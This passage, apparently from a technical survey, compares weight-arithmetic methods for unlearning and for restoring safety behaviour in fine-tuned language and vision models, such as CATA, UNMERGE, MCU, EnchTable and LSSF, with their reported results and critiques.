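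In *CATA*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the signs of weight changes to combine deletion requests that arrive one after another. For each request, they fine-tune the original CLIP on the new forget set and reverse the resulting weight change. They then merge the reversed changes from all requests so far, much as in TIES, keeping the largest 30% of entries in each change and averaging only those with the winning sign. Finally, they scale the result by 0.7 and add it to the original model.

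After CLIP ViT-B/32 had forgotten five ImageNet classes in turn with CATA, its accuracy was 0% on the first four and 2% on the fifth. With plain averaging, accuracy on the first class had risen back from 0% to 16%, and accuracy on the fifth was still 34%. On the retained classes, accuracy was 54.33% with CATA and 57.75% with plain averaging, compared with 59.36% for the original model. Plain averaging also did better on all the other tests of retained ability, so CATA's higher overall score (95.98 against 88.94) comes entirely from forgetting.

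Lin and colleagues attribute the recovery under plain averaging to conflicting updates, but dilution could also explain it. If only one of five requests changes a weight, plain averaging divides that change by five, while CATA keeps it at full size. With plain averaging, accuracy on the retained classes rose after every new request, as it would if the combined update were getting weaker. Comparing the two methods with combined updates of equal strength would distinguish between the two explanations.

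CATA's vote does not include a, the weight change that gives a descendant its skill. If the developer added a to the vote, the rule would become ordinary TIES, with the same risk of deleting either a or the forgetting update u. A developer could instead use CATA to build u from several requests and then add u to each descendant. Each new request can alter entries from earlier ones, so the developer would have to subtract the old u before adding the new one. Lin and colleagues applied CATA's result only to the original CLIP, not to a descendant.

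### Weighting each entry by its importance

Sign agreement does not show how much a weight matters to the skill. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measure this with gradients on two data sets. For weight i, let fᵢ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and rᵢ the gradient on the retain set. They multiply the entry uᵢ by

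wᵢ = |fᵢ| / (|fᵢ| + |rᵢ|)

and add the result to the fine-tuned model, which gives θ0 + a + w ⊙ u. A tiny constant in the fraction prevents division by zero. A second version squares both gradients, which pushes the weights closer to 0 or 1. If the retain gradient is three times the forget gradient, the first version keeps a quarter of the entry and the second keeps a tenth.

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on all the invented authors in TOFU. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the original Llama on only the authors to be forgotten, and subtracted the resulting weight change from the first model. These are the average results for the model with one billion weights when it had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value, with 0 as the ideal. Extraction strength measures how readily the model reproduces the reference answers.

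| Model | Forget quality | General usefulness | Extraction, forgotten authors | Extraction, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −11.81 | 0.599 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| Never trained on forgotten authors | 0 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.748 |
| Plain subtraction | −6.17 | 0.495 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| Weighted by gradients | −0.69 | 0.556 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
| Weighted by squared gradients | −0.87 | 0.562 | 0.080 | 0.414 |

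Weighting nearly doubled what the model kept about the retained authors, but it still kept only about half as much as the reference model. Some of the gain comes from a weaker update, because no weight exceeds 1. When Cai and colleagues multiplied the whole vector by one constant instead, a well-chosen constant gave reasonable results, but small changes to it affected the results a great deal.

As in the Harry Potter experiment on Phi-1.5, fine-tuning had taught the model the unwanted material, so the forgetting update u had to cancel part of the fine-tuning change a instead of something in the original weights θ0.

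In the four-weight example, the skill gradients at the base have sizes 1.6, 0.4, 0 and 0.1, and the memory score's gradients have sizes 1, 0, 1 and 0. The rule therefore keeps 38% of the first entry of u, none of the second and all of the third. The memory score falls from 0.80 to 0.07, and the skill loss rises by 0.05. Plain addition with λ lowered to 0.66 would reduce the memory score by the same amount but raise the skill loss by 0.18.

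The skill gradient is zero at the descendant's own weights, because training has finished, so the rule would keep the first entry whole if it used gradients measured there. Cai and colleagues measured gradients at the base model, and report that using the fine-tuned model made little difference. Averaging the squared gradients of single examples would be safer because it measures sensitivity, as the curvature constraint in K-FADE does, although it treats each weight separately.

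The rule protects only what the retain set contains, so protecting a medical skill requires computing gradients on medical data. It doesn't require all of that data, since a fifth of the examples gave results close to those from the full sets.

### Directions and layer inputs

A rule that treats each weight separately can't recognize changes that cancel on the skill's inputs. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, therefore work with the inputs to each layer. They build on the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a task vector is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs a layer saw in training. Their method starts with a model trained on both the forget set and the retain set:

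1. Run both data sets through the model and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Find the main input directions for each data set.
3. Compute a matrix F that responds only to the forget set's main directions.
4. Subtract αF from the layer, where α sets the strength.

If T is the layer's whole change in training, F minimizes

‖(T − F)P_F‖² + μ‖FP_R‖² + γ‖F‖²

where P_F and P_R project inputs onto the main directions of the forget and retain sets, and μ and γ are constants. The first term makes F match T on the forget set's inputs, so that subtracting F removes the response to them. The second penalizes F for responding to the retain set's inputs, and the third keeps F short.

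The solution multiplies the response to each forget direction by

1 / (1 + γ + μσ²)

where σ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the nearest direction in the retain set. With γ = 0 and μ = 4, the method would remove all of a response that only the forget set uses, but only a fifth of one that both sets share. It therefore favours the retained data wherever the two overlap. In practice Tang and colleagues stop the optimization after 100 steps, so their updates follow this formula only approximately.

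They tested the method on ResNet-50, an image classifier, by removing groups of five related classes from CIFAR-100. Starting from a pretrained model, the best version had 0.1% accuracy on the unwanted classes and 79.3% on test images of the others, compared with 0% and 80.5% after retraining. NegMerge had 3.4% and 73.5%, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because NegMerge does not use the retain set to compute its update. In a preliminary test on TOFU with a three-billion-weight Llama, forget quality, this time reported as a plain p-value, was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for RMU. General usefulness was nearly the same, at 0.630 and 0.633.

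The method depends on the forget set having directions of its own. When Tang and colleagues used it to forget random images, it changed almost nothing. When they used it to forget half the images of each kind of tree, accuracy fell equally on both halves. The method removes what the forgotten examples have in common, so it is better suited to removing virology than to removing particular patients' records. The directions are also harder to separate in early layers. For the tree classes, overlap with the retained directions averaged between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers and between 0.4 and 0.6 in the last block.

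In all these tests, the edited model had learned both data sets. To adapt the method to a transfer, the owner could record the inputs that medical questions produce in the descendant and shrink the parts of an existing u that act on those inputs. The formula would work the same way, but Tang and colleagues did not test this use.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, combine many forgetting updates for models that process both images and text. They train one adapter per deletion request, always from the same base, and split each adapter's change by singular value decomposition. For two parts with input directions v and v′ and output directions s and s′, the interaction is

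(s·s′)(v·v′)

If this is negative, the parts partly cancel when the developer adds them. The method, called MCU, has four steps:

1. Keep only the strongest parts of each adapter.
2. Scale down the few rows that dominate an adapter's change.
3. Adjust the directions as little as possible so that directions from different requests no longer have negative similarity.
4. Rebuild the adapters and add them together.

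The third step applies to input and output directions separately. This is stricter than necessary, because two negative similarities also give a positive product.

After 50 requests on Qwen2-VL-7B, MCU had 31.4% accuracy on visual questions about the forgotten people and 85.4% on questions about the retained ones. TIES had 39.5% and 78.8%, and DARE had 36.7% and 80.1%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, retained accuracy was 67.4% for MCU but only 36.9% for TIES and 37.5% for DARE. Wang and colleagues say MCU does better because ordinary merging treats these updates like skills and ignores their "suppressive geometry". But no step in MCU depends on whether an update removes knowledge or teaches it. The results show that MCU merges these adapters better, but not that the reason is specific to forgetting.

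A further comparison on Qwen2-VL-7B tested whether the method should remove all overlap between requests:

| Version | Accuracy on forgotten people (%) | Accuracy on retained people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 47.9 | 80.7 |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 36.0 | 84.2 |
| Steps 1 and 2, then strict right angles | 32.8 | 83.1 |
| Full MCU | 31.4 | 85.4 |

Forcing all the directions to be at right angles improved forgetting but lowered retained accuracy by about a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that strict orthogonalization also removes helpful dependencies, because one adapter can help remove another's target. They had earlier left out one adapter at a time and found that its target often stayed partly forgotten. The advantage over strict orthogonalization is small, at 1.4 points of forgetting and 2.3 points of retention, and most of the total improvement comes from the first two steps.

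The helpful dependencies also have no clear counterpart in a transfer. Two forgetting updates can reinforce each other because both suppress answers, but there is no reason to expect a medical skill to help suppress virology answers. If the developer included *a* in the merge, MCU would trim and rotate the skill's directions too. Wang and colleagues added the merged adapter only to the original base.

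### Fitting a safety update to a fine-tuned model

Researchers have tested rules on real descendants when the update restores safe behaviour. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, start with a safety vector, as RESTA does, but compute it from a linearized version of an aligned model that they train on harmful requests. They then adjust this vector d to each descendant in two ways. The first sets its overall strength to

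α = β‖a‖ / ‖d‖

with β usually 0.1, so that the safety update is at most a tenth as long as the descendant's change. The second compares the main singular directions of a and d in each layer, computes an overlap score s, and multiplies that layer's update by e^(−s). Layers where the two changes share directions therefore receive less of the safety update. This requires the base, the descendant and an aligned model with the same architecture, but none of the descendant's training data.

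The table shows results for three public models fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B. The EnchTable results are for the best of its three versions, which changes only the feed-forward layers.

| Model | Code: unsafe (%) | Code: score (%) | Mathematics: unsafe (%) | Mathematics: score (%) | Medicine: unsafe (%) | Medicine: score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 80.2 | 67.4 | 47.1 | 59.7 | 8.3 | 73.7 |
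| RESTA | 2.0 | 61.6 | 4.2 | 44.3 | 23.3 | 61.7 |
| TIES | 88.2 | 62.8 | 85.3 | 57.9 | 54.7 | 71.1 |
| EnchTable | 1.9 | 64.4 | 0.6 | 59.6 | 0.2 | 73.8 |

EnchTable lowered the coding model's score by three points and left the other two skills almost unchanged. TIES preserved the skills fairly well but made all three models less safe than before. Larger fine-tuning changes overriding the safety vector cannot fully explain this drop in safety, because that alone would have left safety unchanged.

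On the coding model, interference-aware scaling made the safety vector longer, although the name suggests that it protects the skill by shrinking the vector. When Wu and colleagues added the linearized vector without scaling, the coding score stayed at exactly 67.4% and the unsafe rate was 80.6%, probably because the raw vector was too short to have any effect. They did not test the overlap score separately, so it is unclear whether reducing the update in overlapping layers helped.

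The overall scaling rule also suits safety better than forgetting. Fine-tuning causes the loss of safety, so it makes sense to apply a larger repair to a model that fine-tuning has changed more. But the unwanted knowledge is already in the base model, so a descendant that has barely changed still contains all of it, and this rule would give that descendant almost no forgetting update. In the four-weight example, a β of 0.1 sets λ to about 0.11 before any reduction for overlap, and the memory score falls only from 0.80 to 0.68.

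Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, filter the safety vector before adding it. They run 128 harmful questions, with refusals as answers, through the aligned base model and find the main directions of each layer's output. With these directions as the columns of a matrix Q, the descendant receives

θ0 + a + αQQᵀd

in each layer, so only the part of d that pushes the output along those directions remains. The number of directions varies by layer, depending on how widely the layer's output is spread across them. The full method also gives extra weight to the strongest directions.

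On a Llama 3.1 8B model fully fine-tuned to answer medical questions, LSSF raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 11% to 99%. The model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, fell from 0.44 to 0.42. RESTA raised the refusal rate to 91% but lowered the BLEU score to 0.18. On a version trained to sort news by topic, LSSF lowered accuracy by one point and RESTA lowered it by 17.

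Zhou and colleagues argue that safety occupies a small set of directions separate from general ability. As evidence, they trained Llama 3.1 to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, which lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.29 to 20.03. When they instead added only the filtered part of that weight change to the original model, that model became equally resistant and scored 68.52.

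### The objection that safety has no directions of its own

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety has its own directions in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from its aligned version's weights and took the strongest singular directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They did the same with models they had trained only to answer safely.

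They then fine-tuned the safe models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the subspace. Both kinds of weight change had about the same share of their squared length there, no more than in random subspaces of the same size. If the subspace were specific to safety, the share should have been larger for harmful training than for mathematics. The strongest directions still affected behaviour more than random ones did. Keeping them made the mathematics model better at mathematics and the harmful model more harmful.

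In a second experiment, a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. Removing the candidate safety directions from the weight change lowered both harmfulness and mathematical ability. It reduced mathematical ability faster than removing random directions did, and harmfulness at a similar rate. Comparing the updates did not reveal a shared safety region either. Among the useful, harmful and safety updates, the harmful and safety updates were never the pair that overlapped most. The models' activations on harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped.

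Ponkshe and colleagues tested different directions from the ones LSSF uses, so their results do not refute its scores, but they do weaken the explanation. LSSF chooses directions that are strong on harmful questions without checking whether they are equally strong on harmless ones. Its filter may work because it discards a large part of the safety vector that harms general ability, even if the part it keeps is not specific to safety. Replacing the chosen directions with the same number of random ones would test this.

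The objection probably matters more for forgetting, because a forgetting update has to disable knowledge that a refusal can leave intact. If a medical model represents viral entry the same way for hazardous and ordinary questions, a filter that keeps the shared directions in u damages the model's medical skill, and one that removes them leaves the hazardous knowledge in place. Unmerge's formula removes them, and filtering by EnchTable's overlap score would too.

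The experiments covered only linear subspaces and only safety. Other subjects may be easier to separate, just as the classes that Unmerge removed were easier to separate in later layers. Before relying on a filter, a developer should therefore measure the overlap between the forget set and the skill, and compare it with the overlap for unrelated text.

### Who can run each rule, and which change it favours

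The table describes how a developer would use each rule for a transfer. For EnchTable and LSSF, the developer would replace the safety vector with a forgetting update.

| Rule | Who can run it | Which side it favours in a conflict | Tested on descendants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegMerge | The base's developer, with the forget set | Forgetting, on the few weights it keeps | No |
| CATA | The base's developer, with every forget set | Forgetting; the larger total wins among requests | No |
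| Per-parameter weighting | Someone with both data sets | Whichever data set has the larger gradient | Yes, but the fine-tuning had taught the unwanted facts |
| Unmerge | Someone with both data sets | The skill, in shared directions | No |
| MCU | The base's developer, with one adapter per request | Forgetting; the skill plays no part | No |
| EnchTable | Anyone with u and the weights of the base and descendant | The skill, in layers where the changes overlap | Yes, for safety |
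| LSSF | The base's developer, with sample inputs for the filter | The update, in the directions it keeps | Yes, for safety |

The developer can run NegMerge, CATA, MCU or LSSF once and send every owner the same update, but none of these methods can protect a particular skill. Neither can an update from K-FADE or ILU, which protects general text or is meant to withstand later training. EnchTable adapts to each descendant without its data, but it infers what matters to the skill from the weight changes alone, so it can't protect an ability that the base model already had and fine-tuning didn't change.

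Per-parameter weighting and Unmerge could work without one party holding both data sets. For per-parameter weighting, the developer would send u and the size of the forget gradient at each weight to the owner, who would compute the retain gradients privately. For Unmerge, the two sides would exchange the main input directions of their data sets. But gradients and input directions can reveal something about the data, so sharing them may not be acceptable for patient records or hazardous research.

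An owner who runs the rule also controls how much forgetting the descendant receives, and has a commercial reason to protect the skill. Without the forget set, the owner cannot check whether the forgetting worked, so the developer would have to test the finished model or give the owner test questions that do not reveal the forgotten material.
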